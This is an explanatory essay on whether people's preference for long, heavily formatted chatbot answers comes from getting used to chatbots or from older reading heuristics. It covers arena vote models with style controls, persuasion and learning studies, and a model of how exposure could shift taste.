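# Have raters learned to like long, heavily formatted chatbot answers? Telling habituation apart from stable reading heuristics

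## The question, and how votes measure a preference for style

People who compare two chatbot answers to the same prompt tend to choose the longer one, and the one with more headings, bold text and lists. This pattern appears in votes on public websites, ratings by research participants and comparisons of medical answers. Readers may have learned this preference from chatbots, or they may judge chatbots by habits they formed long before on essays, reports and web pages.

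Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to keep a pot of supermarket basil alive and gets two answers. The first says, in three sentences of plain prose, that the pot holds too many seedlings and should be split between several pots, that the pots should stand on a bright windowsill, and that they need water when the top of the soil feels dry. The second gives the same advice under two headings, with "split the plant" and "bright light" in bold, a bullet before each step, and a short list of common mistakes at the end. The headings and bullets come from markdown, plain-text marks that a chat window displays as formatting. A rater (anyone whose judgment of a chatbot answer is recorded, paid or volunteer) will quite often pick the formatted version, and the question is why.

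The rater may prefer the formatted answer out of habit. A plain paragraph may look unfinished to someone who has read hundreds of chatbot answers, most of them formatted. Habituation here means coming to prefer a style through exposure to it, and exposure means how much chatbot output in that style a person has read. Psychologists normally use the word for nearly the opposite, a response that weakens as a stimulus repeats.

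A rater who had never used a chatbot could make the same choice. Length suggests effort and headings suggest careful organization, and both are quicker to check than whether basil really grows badly when crowded. Judging a text by surface features like these is a reading heuristic. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting.

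Raters may simply prefer the formatted answer because it is better. It contains a list of mistakes that the plain one lacks, and its bullets are easier to follow while cooking. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) gives this explanation some support. When its participants commented in their own words on the answers they rated, 32% praised detail and 12% praised brevity. People who asked more often for shorter answers in their other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings, so the weight on length partly reflects a preference that people can state. Usefulness is only a partial explanation, though. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers were systematically longer, but preference ran against the scores for safety-critical quality.

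Composition change can raise or lower the average preference for formatting over time, even if no individual's taste changes. The people who vote this year may differ from those who voted two years ago, they may ask different questions, or the sites may show them different chatbots.

All of these explanations can hold at once. A rater may arrive with some trust in headings and come to trust them more after seeing chatbots use them in mostly good answers, while the share of such raters on a voting site grows. It is therefore more useful to ask how much each explanation contributes than which one is true, and that requires measuring the size of the preference itself.

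### From votes to strengths

Much of the evidence comes from arenas, public sites where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known arena, which opened in 2023 and had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. Visitors enter any prompt, see the two answers side by side, and can continue the chat before voting. They pick a winner, declare a tie or mark both answers as bad, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its designers chose comparisons over scores out of ten because strangers cannot easily apply the same scoring standard.

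A single vote carries little information. It records that one answer beat another on one prompt, with no reason attached. Simple win percentages mislead as well, since a model that mostly met weak opponents will look strong. Arenas therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number, its strength, and ties the chance of winning to the difference between two strengths:

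P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of language models A and B, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If the models are equally strong, each should get half the votes. A difference of 1 gives A about 73% of the votes, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%. Only differences matter, so analysts can set the zero point anywhere. They estimate the strengths with logistic regression, which finds the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Because this calculation accounts for the opponent's strength, a win over a strong model raises a rating more than a win over a weak one.

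Arenas publish ratings with values around 1,000 because they stretch and shift the strengths to resemble chess ratings, which doesn't change the predictions. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means the higher-rated model should get about 64% of the votes.

The "strength" in this formula is only a model's tendency to win votes. Anything voters reward adds to it, which could include bullet points as well as correct answers.

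### Putting style into the formula

The usual way to separate the two goes back to LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post of August 2024 from the group that then ran Chatbot Arena. It imagines one model that is accurate but terse and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, well-formatted answers. A single strength cannot describe both qualities, so LMSYS added the style of the two answers to the regression:

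P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + Σ γ_k · Δstyle_k)

The subscript k indexes the style features. LMSYS used four: length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. Δstyle_k is the difference between A's answer and B's answer on feature k. The style coefficient γ_k is the weight the regression gives that difference after accounting for which two models were competing. Σ adds the contributions of all the features. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together from the same votes.

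LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' counts by the sum of those counts, because 20 extra tokens hardly matter in a 500-token answer but double the length of a 20-token one. The result is about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescales the results so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary across all the contests. A value of 1 for length therefore means that A's answer was longer than B's by a margin fairly ordinary for that arena.

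LMSYS reported a coefficient of about 0.25 for length. At that value, if two models are equally strong and A's answer is one standard deviation longer but otherwise the same in style, A's probability of winning the vote is σ(0.25), or about 0.56. If A's answer is two standard deviations longer, the probability is about 0.62.

The same coefficient changes the chance of winning less when the models are unevenly matched. If A is already a full unit stronger, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length raises its chance from 73% to about 78%, a gain of under five points, compared with six in the even contest. With a coefficient of 0.25, that advantage always multiplies the odds, the ratio of wins to losses, by about 1.28. It also offsets a 0.25 deficit in strength, or some 43 points on the chess-like scale, giving the weaker model an even chance of winning.

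Some studies publish the change in odds instead of the coefficient, and a percentage change in odds sounds larger than the change in win rate it produces. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports 11% higher odds for bold text in a French arena, which would turn an even contest into roughly 53 to 47. It also standardises the plain difference between two answers, whereas LMSYS standardises the proportional difference, so their coefficients cannot be compared directly.

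Raw win rates can also overstate how much length matters. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat assistant from the same base model, then invited people to compare the results. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Yet the length coefficient from that round was only 0.17, with a 95% interval that reached just below zero. Lists and bold text explained part of the longer answers' advantage, as did the strengths of the assistants that happened to write at length.

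With the style terms in place, the strengths estimate how often A would beat B if their answers did not differ in the measured features. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar estimate slightly earlier, using an AI judge rather than human voters. One version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of its comparisons against a fixed set of reference answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Setting the length term to zero narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The AI judge may well have been more swayed by length than a person would be, so these figures are weak evidence of how strongly people favour length.

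The method has since spread. According to Huang and colleagues, the style-controlled ranking has been the default view of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard since May 2025. *MedArena* (2026) applies the formula to clinicians' votes and adds a term for citations, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time.

### Why the coefficient is an association

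A length coefficient of 0.25 means that longer answers won more often than the two models' strengths would predict. It does not show that lengthening an answer by one standard deviation would win six more votes in every hundred, because longer answers differ from shorter ones in many ways besides length.

The model strengths remove one source of confounding. If A is always better than B and always wordier, s_A captures its higher quality and the length coefficient is unaffected. But answers also vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose B declines a harmless request in one line while A answers it in full. A deserves to win, but the regression also counts this as a long answer beating a short one. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question on which one model shows its work step by step, which makes the answer longer and may also make it right. Zilinskas and colleagues list correctness, refusals,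 task type and prompt difficulty among the factors that correlate with style and that the model strengths don't control for.

Style features also tend to occur together. A long answer has more room for lists, and lists usually come with some bold text. When LMSYS left length out of its regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111; when it included length, the coefficient fell to 0.031, even though the votes were the same. Because these features seldom appear separately, the coefficient for lists depends heavily on which other features the analyst includes.

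LMSYS and Dubois and colleagues also disagree, partly about words, over what controlling for style is supposed to remove. LMSYS treats length as a possible confounder, an outside influence that distorts the measurement of ability. Dubois and colleagues treat it as a mediator, meaning that the model produces a long answer and the length then sways the judge. In their view, setting the length term to zero removes the part of a model's success that runs through length. This is a good idea if the extra length is padding, but it discards quality if the extra sentences contain the extra help. The calculation is the same in both cases, and we can't tell from the votes which one applies.

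Researchers could test whether presentation itself affects votes by showing raters, at random, pairs of answers that say the same thing and differ only in presentation. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

If raters prefer the bulleted version of identical advice, added information cannot be the reason, but ease of use might be. The preference could also come from habituation or an older reading heuristic. Even a perfect experiment of this kind could not tell which, because a rater who learned to like bullets from chatbots casts the same vote as one who already liked them. Separating the two requires evidence of what raters had read and what they preferred before they read it.

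A rise in the length coefficient over time doesn't by itself show that raters have come to like longer answers, because the coefficient pools everyone who voted and the mix of voters can change. Suppose half the voters in an arena weigh length at 0.1 and half at 0.4, so that the pooled coefficient is about 0.25. If the second group grows to four fifths of the voters, the coefficient rises to about 0.34, even though no individual voter's taste has changed.

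### Why the source of the taste matters

Companies use votes and ratings to train chatbots as well as to rank them. In the standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer collects people's choices between answers and adjusts the model to produce more of what they chose. This assumes that the choices reflect what people want. If raters prefer structured answers because structure helps them, training on their votes gives them more help. But if they prefer structured answers because earlier chatbots made such answers familiar, training on their votes reproduces the earlier chatbots' style in later ones. Votes would then be weaker evidence of what people want, because they would partly measure what people have recently been reading.

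Votes that reflect a learned taste would still have some value, because a person who has grown fond of bullet points really does like them. But an acquired taste might fade if chatbots changed their style, and people with a different reading history might not share it. A developer who treats it as a fixed fact about readers could devote a lot of training to making answers longer for no lasting benefit.

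Huang and colleagues give a small example of how votes can affect a model's style. After their first round of voting, each AI agent that had trained an assistant received that assistant's contests and the votes on them, with no hint about what patterns they contained. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had come last, with a median answer of 61 tokens. After three more days of training, its median was 508 tokens, and its deficit against a reference assistant from NVIDIA had shrunk from 207 rating points to 35. The assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra instead cut its median from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with the reference. The ratings already control for length and formatting, so the DeepSeek-trained assistant probably improved in other respects as well. At 61 tokens, many of its earlier answers may have left out what people had asked for.

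## What readers favoured before chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People who judged texts before then had read few or no chatbot answers, so if they already favoured long or structured writing, they cannot have learned that preference from chatbots. Studies of persuasion, learning and early language models can therefore serve as a baseline for what readers favoured before chatbots.

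If a researcher in 2019 had shown a panel the two answers about supermarket basil and 56% had chosen the formatted one, habituation to chatbots could not have explained the result. If 62% of a similar panel chose the formatted answer today, reading chatbot answers would be one possible cause of the six-point rise. If the figure were still 56%, that reading would probably have had little effect.

The older studies described below had no such panel. They used other kinds of text, and several measured opinions or test scores instead of choices between two answers. They are better at showing that a preference existed than how strong it was.

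### Long arguments and many arguments

Social psychologists became interested in message length because they wanted to know how people form opinions without thinking hard. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) distinguished two ways of judging a message. In systematic processing, readers weigh the arguments. In heuristic processing, they rely on a simple rule, such as trusting experts or agreeing with people they like, which takes less effort but leads to more mistakes. In a later chapter, Chaiken listed a message's length and number of arguments among the surface features that can guide heuristic processing.

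Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, suggested that people may learn the rule that length implies strength if the strong messages they meet tend to be longer and more detailed than the weak ones. They expected readers who knew little about a subject to rely on this rule most, because such readers have few facts of their own to check an argument against.

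They tested this on psychology students at the University of Wisconsin, Milwaukee, 120 of whom completed both sessions. In the first session the students gave their opinion on preserving the environment, then spent two minutes listing facts about it and two more listing relevant things they had done. The researchers counted the entries and divided the students into groups with low, medium and high knowledge. A week or two later each student read a made-up interview in which a biology graduate student gave three arguments against preservation. Some students read strong arguments and others weak ones, and each argument came in a long version of about 160 words or a short version of about half that.

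The long versions were wordier and more detailed, but they made essentially the same points, and students in a pretest rated both versions as similarly strong. This makes them close to a content-matched pair, meaning two texts that say the same thing and differ only in presentation. The whole messages were roughly 230 and 480 words long, a range that includes many chatbot answers.

The table shows the students' opinions after reading, on a 15-point scale where a higher number means the student had moved further towards the interviewee's position. Each figure is an average across the strong and weak messages.

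| Knowledge of the topic | After long arguments | After short arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| High | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

Among the students who knew least, the difference of a point and a half was statistically significant. In the other groups, length made almost no difference. The contrast between the groups is less certain, because each combination of knowledge, strength and length had only 8 to 14 students, and the test of whether the effect of length depended on knowledge was not statistically significant. The experiment is decent evidence that length swayed uninformed readers, but weaker evidence that it had no effect on informed ones.

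Wood and colleagues also asked the students how strong, well thought out, convincing and fair the message was. These ratings are closer to an arena vote than a change of opinion is, and length affected them much less. On the combined 15-point rating, strong arguments scored almost five points higher than weak ones. Long messages scored about half a point higher than short ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The students rated the interviewee as somewhat more expert when he spoke at length, though. Perhaps length persuaded them by making the speaker seem knowledgeable, without making his arguments seem better. An arena voter who takes a longer answer as a sign of a more capable model would be reasoning in much the same way.

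Other experiments varied the number of arguments. Wood and colleagues cite one by Petty and Cacioppo, in which people who seemed to be judging by simple rules agreed more with a message that had nine arguments than with one that had three. Chaiken compared six arguments with two drawn at random from the six. Her analysis covered 183 University of Massachusetts students, who read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to a trimester system. Six arguments shifted opinion by 2.67 points on a 15-point scale, compared with 1.47 points for two.

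The details of this result fit poorly with a reading heuristic. Some of the students expected to discuss the topic of their interview at a later session, which gave them a reason to read carefully. They spent longer on the text and remembered more of it, and the additional arguments made a significant difference among them. The difference was smaller and not significant among students who expected to discuss something else. A careful reader may well find six arguments more persuasive than two without using any shortcut.

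The evidence for even that pattern is weak. Chaiken's test for a difference between the two groups of students was not significant. When an interviewer phoned the students about ten days later and asked for their opinions again, the order had reversed. The additional arguments made a difference of about 1.5 points among the less involved students and about 0.9 among the more involved ones. Experiments of this size could detect that more arguments persuade people, but they could not reliably show which people are persuaded most.

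In a second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, Chaiken compared the effect of more arguments with that of a likable speaker. Some students read five arguments from an administrator who had insulted their university and city, and others read one argument from an administrator who had praised them. When the proposed change was several years away, and so mattered little to the students, the one argument from the likable speaker moved opinion by 4.68 points and the five from the unlikable speaker by 2.18. Arenas remove this kind of cue by keeping the models anonymous, so length and formatting may count for more there than when people know whose answer they are reading.

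In all these experiments, each student also read only one message, on a position most students opposed, with no other message to compare it with, whereas an arena voter asks their own question and reads two answers side by side. This makes a difference in length hard to miss.

### Structure that helps people learn

Evidence about structure comes from educational psychology, where "signalling" means using cues to direct a learner's attention to the important parts of a lesson. In a summary of the research, the Australian Catholic University explains that these cues free up mental space, which students can use to connect new ideas with what they already know.

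The summary rests on four meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The largest, by Schneider and colleagues (2018), covered 103 studies and 12,201 participants. Another, by Alpizar, Adesope and Wong, covered 29 experiments and 2,726 participants. The meta-analyses probably share some studies, so their totals can't simply be added together. Even so, they provide far more evidence than the persuasion experiments.

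Richter, Scheiter and Eitel, in *Data for meta-analysis*, estimate the benefit of one type of signal, which shows readers which part of a text belongs with which part of a picture. They screened 1,060 articles and kept 27 studies, with 2,464 participants. Signals improved comprehension and transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to a new problem. The correlation between having signals and scoring well was 0.17 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.22). If scores follow a bell curve and the groups are equal in size, a randomly chosen learner with signals would outscore a randomly chosen one without them about 60% of the time. The signals mainly helped learners who knew little about the subject beforehand.

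These figures measure what people learned, not which version they liked. A page with many bold phrases may look thorough and win more votes than a plain page that teaches just as well. The signalling studies therefore support the idea that structured answers can be more useful, but they provide no direct evidence that readers before 2022 preferred structure. Readers could reasonably have formed that preference if headings and highlights had often helped them.

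Chatbot formatting also only loosely resembles the signals in these studies. *Data for meta-analysis* gives the example of colour coding, which might link a label in the text to one part of a diagram. Most chatbot answers have no diagram, and their headings and bold phrases organise only text. A signal also has to single something out, as one bold warning in a recipe does. Bold phrases in every line don't show the reader where to look, so a benefit from sparing emphasis does not extend to heavy formatting.

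In the Wisconsin experiment, long messages with hardly any new information swayed readers who knew little about the subject. In the signalling studies, visual cues helped such readers understand the material. Many arena voters are probably in the same position, since people often ask chatbots about things they don't know well. If such a voter picks the longer answer with more headings, the voter may be relying on a misleading shortcut, responding to real help, or doing some of each.

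### What raters of early model outputs chose

Human comparisons of early language models are a closer baseline because the task resembles an arena vote. In 2020 OpenAI released a large set of judgments of machine-written summaries. Raters saw two summaries of a Reddit post and marked on a nine-point slider which was better and how sure they were. They also scored individual summaries of Reddit posts and news articles from 1 to 7. This was two years before ChatGPT, but the raters did read machine-written text as part of the job.

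Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, went back to these judgments to find out what the raters had rewarded. They described each summary by a set of features, such as being fluent, containing an invented fact, or belonging to the shortest quarter of all the summaries. They then treated the features as if they were players in a league. Whenever one summary beat another, each of its features earned a win over each feature of the loser, apart from features that the two shared. The Bradley–Terry model turned these wins into strengths. Hu and colleagues use it in a form that is equivalent to the one used for arenas:

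P(feature i beats feature j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Here p_i and p_j are the strengths of the two features, scaled so that the strengths of all the features add up to 1.

In a sample of 5,000 Reddit comparisons, raters marked summaries down for being short, but beyond a certain point additional length hardly helped. Being in the shortest quarter by character count had a strength of 0.0139, among the five least favoured features. The third quarter scored 0.0320 and the longest 0.0335. These strengths imply that the longest quarter would beat the shortest in about 71% of their contests, but would beat the third quarter in only 51%.

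Seven features mattered more than being in the longest quarter of texts. The strongest, at 0.0742, was serving the same purpose as the original post, such as asking for advice, and clarity came second. The weakest feature was having many invented facts, at 0.0067.

Raters of news summaries favoured length more clearly, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the extra detail a longer summary can hold. The features raters liked best varied between kinds of text more than their dislikes did. They disliked summaries that were too short, went off topic or contained many invented facts.

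Hu and colleagues' league gives all of a winning summary's features equal credit for the win, an assumption the researchers themselves call quite strong. It also does not hold other features constant when it compares lengths. Short summaries often left out important parts of the original, so a rater who cared only about omissions would still have made short summaries look unpopular. Early raters turned down very brief outputs, but the missing content may have been the reason.

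A slightly later set of votes avoids part of this problem. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,240 comparisons from a collection of Chatbot Arena conversations published in 2023. The voters were using a chatbot site, so their votes are not a pre-chatbot baseline, but ChatGPT had been public for about a year at most, which limits how much of its writing they could have read. The researchers counted the words in each answer and had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rate the answer on properties such as clarity, wealth of information and formatting. They then put 29 properties into one regression, which estimates the weight on length separately from the weight on information, to the extent that GPT-4-Turbo rated information correctly.

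Voters favoured length above every other property in casual conversation and questions of value. Length was also among their top three properties for advice and questions of knowledge, and good formatting was in the top three for advice. Neither was in the top three for creative writing or everyday tasks, where voters cared more about novelty and whether the answer met the constraints in the request. On average across all types of request, an answer free of severe errors had a 63% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer that contained them.

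The weight on length shows that voters already preferred longer answers early on, when they had had less time to form a habit than later voters. Nobody has established how quickly such a habit would develop, so it is hard to say how much the shorter time matters. The result for formatting is harder to use, because GPT-4-Turbo was judging whether an answer was well formatted. An answer with a single short list can earn a high mark for that, so voters who favoured well-formatted answers did not necessarily want more formatting.

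These early results cannot soundly be combined with recent ones to show a trend, because the studies use different scales. Zilinskas and colleagues report that in French votes released in July 2026, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, with formatting and several features of language held constant. Li and colleagues record only which answer was longer, not by how much, and Hu and colleagues sort summaries into quarters.

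### From old tastes to present votes

The pre-chatbot evidence on length is much stronger than the evidence on heavy formatting. Hu and colleagues' list of features includes length, accuracy, focus, fluency and word choice, but not headings, bold text or bullets, and a short summary of a Reddit post has little room for them. The persuasion experiments used interview transcripts, and the signalling studies measured learning. None of these studies shows whether a reader in 2020 would have chosen an answer with four headings and a dozen bold phrases over plain paragraphs with the same content. Habituation could therefore explain more of the taste for markdown than of the taste for length.

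The older evidence on length also covers only some of the choices that voters now face. A dislike of very short outputs can explain why a one-line answer loses, but not why someone would choose 900 tokens over 500. Even summaries in the longest quarter of the Reddit set were much shorter than 500 tokens. If the preference for longer text levelled off among chatbot answers as it did among those summaries, a dislike of very short answers could account for much of a positive length coefficient, because the regression fits one slope to short and long answers alike. Researchers could check this by estimating the coefficient separately for pairs in which both answers are already long.

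A preference for length that predates chatbots can still be learned. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012) describes heuristics as well-learned everyday rules, and notes that people differ in how far they trust a rule in a particular situation. Someone who learned at school that long essays earn good marks would apply that rule to chatbot answers. Over years of use, their trust in the rule could grow if long answers tended to be better, or shrink if many turned out to be padded. The baseline therefore refutes only the claim that people would have no preference for length without chatbots. It doesn't show whether chatbots have since strengthened or weakened that preference.

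Chatbots write long answers and voters like long answers, but this match doesn't by itself show that voters have adapted to chatbots. Human raters influenced the chatbots' style before the public saw it. According to Hu and colleagues, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human comparisons. If those raters disliked brief outputs as much as the raters of the summaries did, the training would have pushed the model towards longer answers. Chatbots' answers would then have matched voters' preferences from the first day, without any habituation.

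To test whether raters' tastes have changed, researchers could show raters today the same pairs of summaries that OpenAI's raters judged in 2020. OpenAI released the pairs with the raters' verdicts, so researchers could fit the same model to both sets of answers. Using identical texts would rule out a change in what raters see. If raters now penalised short summaries more than raters did in 2020, that would be the first sign of a change in taste. The new raters would need to resemble the old ones. According to Hu and colleagues, OpenAI recruited its raters through the contractors Upwork and Scale AI, most of them came from the United States or Southeast Asia, and three quarters were under 35. The new raters would also need the same instructions, because raters who are told that a good summary is complete will judge length differently from raters who are told that it is concise.

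## How exposure could change a rater's taste, and what each explanation predicts

Showing the summaries from 2020 to new raters could reveal that tastes have changed, but not why. Reading chatbot answers might lead people to grow fond of the layout, expect it, trust it, or tire of it. Each of these effects involves a different kind of learning, so each leads to different predictions about who should like formatted answers and what should happen when people stop reading them.

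### A rater's taste as a sum

One person's taste for a feature, such as bold text, can be written as a sum:

taste(i,t) = a(i) + λ · E(i,t) + p(t)

Here i stands for a person and t for a date. Taste is measured on the same scale as the style coefficient. The person's fixed taste, a(i), is the taste they would have had without chatbots. E(i,t) is their exposure to that feature by date t, and the exposure effect λ is the change in taste per unit of exposure. The last term, p(t), covers anything that moves everyone's taste at once, such as a fashion for bulleted news summaries.

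If raters habituate to a style, λ is above zero. If they apply a purely stable heuristic, λ is zero. If there is satiation, meaning that raters like a style less after much exposure to it, λ is below zero.

A rater can have both a large a(i) and a positive λ. Suppose E counts formatted answers in thousands, λ is 0.05, and p(t) is zero. A rater who had a taste of 0.20 from years of reading office reports has since read two thousand formatted answers. Her taste is now 0.20 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30, and when two answers are otherwise evenly matched, she picks the one with more bold text about 57% of the time, up from 55%. Chatbots have changed her taste, but two thirds of it was there before she first used one.

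The equation also shows why simple comparisons can mislead. If researchers compare two people on the same day, p(t) cancels out, but a difference in taste could come from a(i) as easily as from exposure. If they follow one person over time, a(i) cancels out, but p(t) may have moved. Comparing the changes in two groups removes both:

change in group 1 − change in group 2 = λ · (exposure added in group 1 − exposure added in group 2)

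If heavy users' average taste rose by 0.12 while they read two thousand formatted answers, and light users' rose by 0.03 while they read two hundred, λ would be 0.09 / 1.8, or 0.05 per thousand answers. This assumes that λ is the same in both groups and that p(t) moved both groups' taste equally.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people through a steep rise in exposure to chatbots, but did not measure their taste for formatting at both times. In November 2023, its 530 participants wrote down how they wanted AI to behave. Between then and September 2025, the share who used chatbots daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. When shown their old statements, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. People's stated wishes therefore seem fairly stable, but it is easy to agree with something you wrote yourself,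 and a general wish about AI is very different from a taste for bold text. The 2023 ratings are also little help in measuring a taste for long answers, because the researchers had told the models to keep their answers under 50 words.

### Liking what is familiar

The simplest way exposure could change taste is through the mere exposure effect. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that people come to like a thing more just by encountering it repeatedly. "Mere" means that they only need to be able to perceive it, even if they get no reward or information from it. Some of his evidence was correlational, such as a link between how common a word is and how pleasant its associations are. He also ran experiments that varied how often people encountered nonsense words and symbols.

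According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, liking rises most steeply over the first few exposures and then levels off, and a 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves found an inverted U, with liking climbing to a peak and then declining. *Headlines win elections* reports that about 10 presentations reliably produce the effect, and that it reverses for some kinds of stimuli, especially at 30 or more presentations.

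Someone who asks a chatbot five questions a day reads 30 answers within a week and about 1,800 in a year. If the laboratory figures applied to chatbots, most of the increase in liking would happen in the first few days, and some of it might soon disappear. Researchers who compared people with one year and three years of use would then find no difference, even if exposure had changed both groups' taste during their first week.

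The figures may not apply to chatbot users, though, because people in these experiments often see the same item again for a moment, whereas a chatbot user reads a new text each time and spends longer on it. *Exposure Is Not Enough* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which exposures of under a second had stronger effects than longer ones. In the six experiments of *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, liking for letters, made-up words and abstract images grew more when people rehearsed them mentally. A cook who repeats each bulleted step to herself might therefore grow to like the layout more than someone who skims the same number of answers does.

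Habituation can work this way only if liking also spreads from answers a person has read to new answers in the same style. Gordon and Holyoak (1983) tested this with strings of letters built from an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters may follow which. People who had seen some of the strings also came to prefer new strings that followed the same rules.

Liking gained through exposure may not spread far. *Fluency in the in-out effect* studied words whose consonants move from the front of the mouth to the back, or the reverse. In its two experiments, with 501 people in total, training made the trained pattern easier to process and better liked, but the added liking did not extend to that direction of movement in general. By analogy, a person might come to like new chatbot answers with familiar bullets but not structured writing in general.

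The effect of exposure could also depend on a rater's starting taste. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor’s initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Ratings rose for neutral and mildly pleasant odours, but not for unpleasant or very pleasant ones. If layouts work like odours, λ would be largest among people who start out indifferent to headings, and close to zero among those who already love or hate them. A person with a large a(i) could still have a positive λ, but it would probably be small.

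### Easier reading and new expectations

Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) treat ease of processing as a source of liking. Regular chatbot users learn that the direct answer is usually at the top, the main terms in bold, and a caveat in the last bullet. They find what they need faster and may give the answer credit for that ease. Since this is a reading skill, it would probably take dozens of answers to develop and fade slowly without practice, though that is a guess based on other skills.

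Formatting makes answers somewhat easier to use even without practice. A heading like "Watering" helps a first-time user find the advice about water, so this part of the ease belongs in a(i). Researchers could separate it from the ease that comes with familiarity by timing experienced users and novices as they look for a fact in formatted and plain versions of the same answer. If familiarity helps, formatting should save experienced users more time than it saves novices.

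The French arena provides a little evidence about whether voters prefer answers that are easier to read. Zilinskas and colleagues scored each answer with a reading-ease formula calibrated for French and with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, a common measure of difficulty. Neither score was significantly associated with winning once the regression included length, formatting and the other language features. Voters showed no clear preference for simpler wording, but these formulas ignore layout, so voters may still have found formatted answers easier to use.

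Exposure can also change what people expect without changing what they enjoy. Someone who has read hundreds of formatted answers may see headings as part of a proper answer, much as an office worker expects a letter to open with a greeting. People can learn a norm like this from a modest number of examples. A break from chatbots would not weaken it much, since nothing would replace it, but a few months with chatbots that write plain prose might. The norm would also apply only to chatbots, so the same person could expect bullets from a chatbot and paragraphs from a friend.

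One reading session may be too short to produce any of these changes. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), participants chose between a language model's reply and a human writer's at each of 23 turns. Most preferred the human reply at 20 of the turns, and their preference showed no significant trend over the dialogue. But the share who chose the model's reply ranged from 5% to 68% across turns, so a small drift would have been hard to detect.

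### Trusting format as a sign of quality

A learned cue is a surface feature that a rater has come to trust because it went with good answers in the past. The rater uses it when they can't judge the content directly, even if they don't enjoy it or find it easier to read.

Suppose a person compares answers on subjects they know well and finds that the more heavily formatted one is better 60% of the time. On an unfamiliar subject, with nothing else to go on, they should favour the formatted answer at odds of 60 to 40. On the scale of the vote regression, this is a weight of ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If the formatted answer is better in a share v of cases, the reasonable weight is ln(v / (1 − v)). This weight is zero when v is one half, and when v is lower the person should favour the plainer answer.

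How much formatted text a person has read doesn't directly affect this weight. Someone who had read ten thousand formatted answers would still give formatting zero weight if the formatted answer had been the better one only half the time. So the exposure effect λ is positive for a learned cue only while formatting goes with quality, and people who used different chatbots could reasonably learn different weights.

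Early users may have had good reason to trust formatting. In the French arena, models that used more bold text, lists and headers tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This evidence is partly circular, because voters who liked formatting for any reason would have raised those ratings. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore also compared the arena's rankings with seven benchmarks, tests of ability that do not depend on arena votes. Removing the influence of formatting from the ranking slightly reduced its agreement with all seven, whereas agreement should have risen if formatting had nothing to do with ability. None of the differences was statistically clear, so this is only a hint that formatting was still a sign of ability.

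A cue stops being a sign of anything else about an answer once developers can easily add it, and formatting was already an unreliable sign by 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang reported in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models once the regression controlled for style. Goedecke gives a more extreme case in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that wrote very long answers full of emoji, and it ranked second, while the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

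Voters can unlearn the cue only if they find out which answers were bad. Goedecke argues that people are poor judges of what strong models write, and describes two long answers about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India that he could not choose between. A programmer who runs neatly formatted but broken code learns within a minute that it fails, while someone who asks about Cornwallis may never learn which answer was right. Trust in formatting should therefore change quickly among people who use chatbots for code and slowly among people who ask about history. Time away from chatbots should hardly change it, because a break provides no new evidence.

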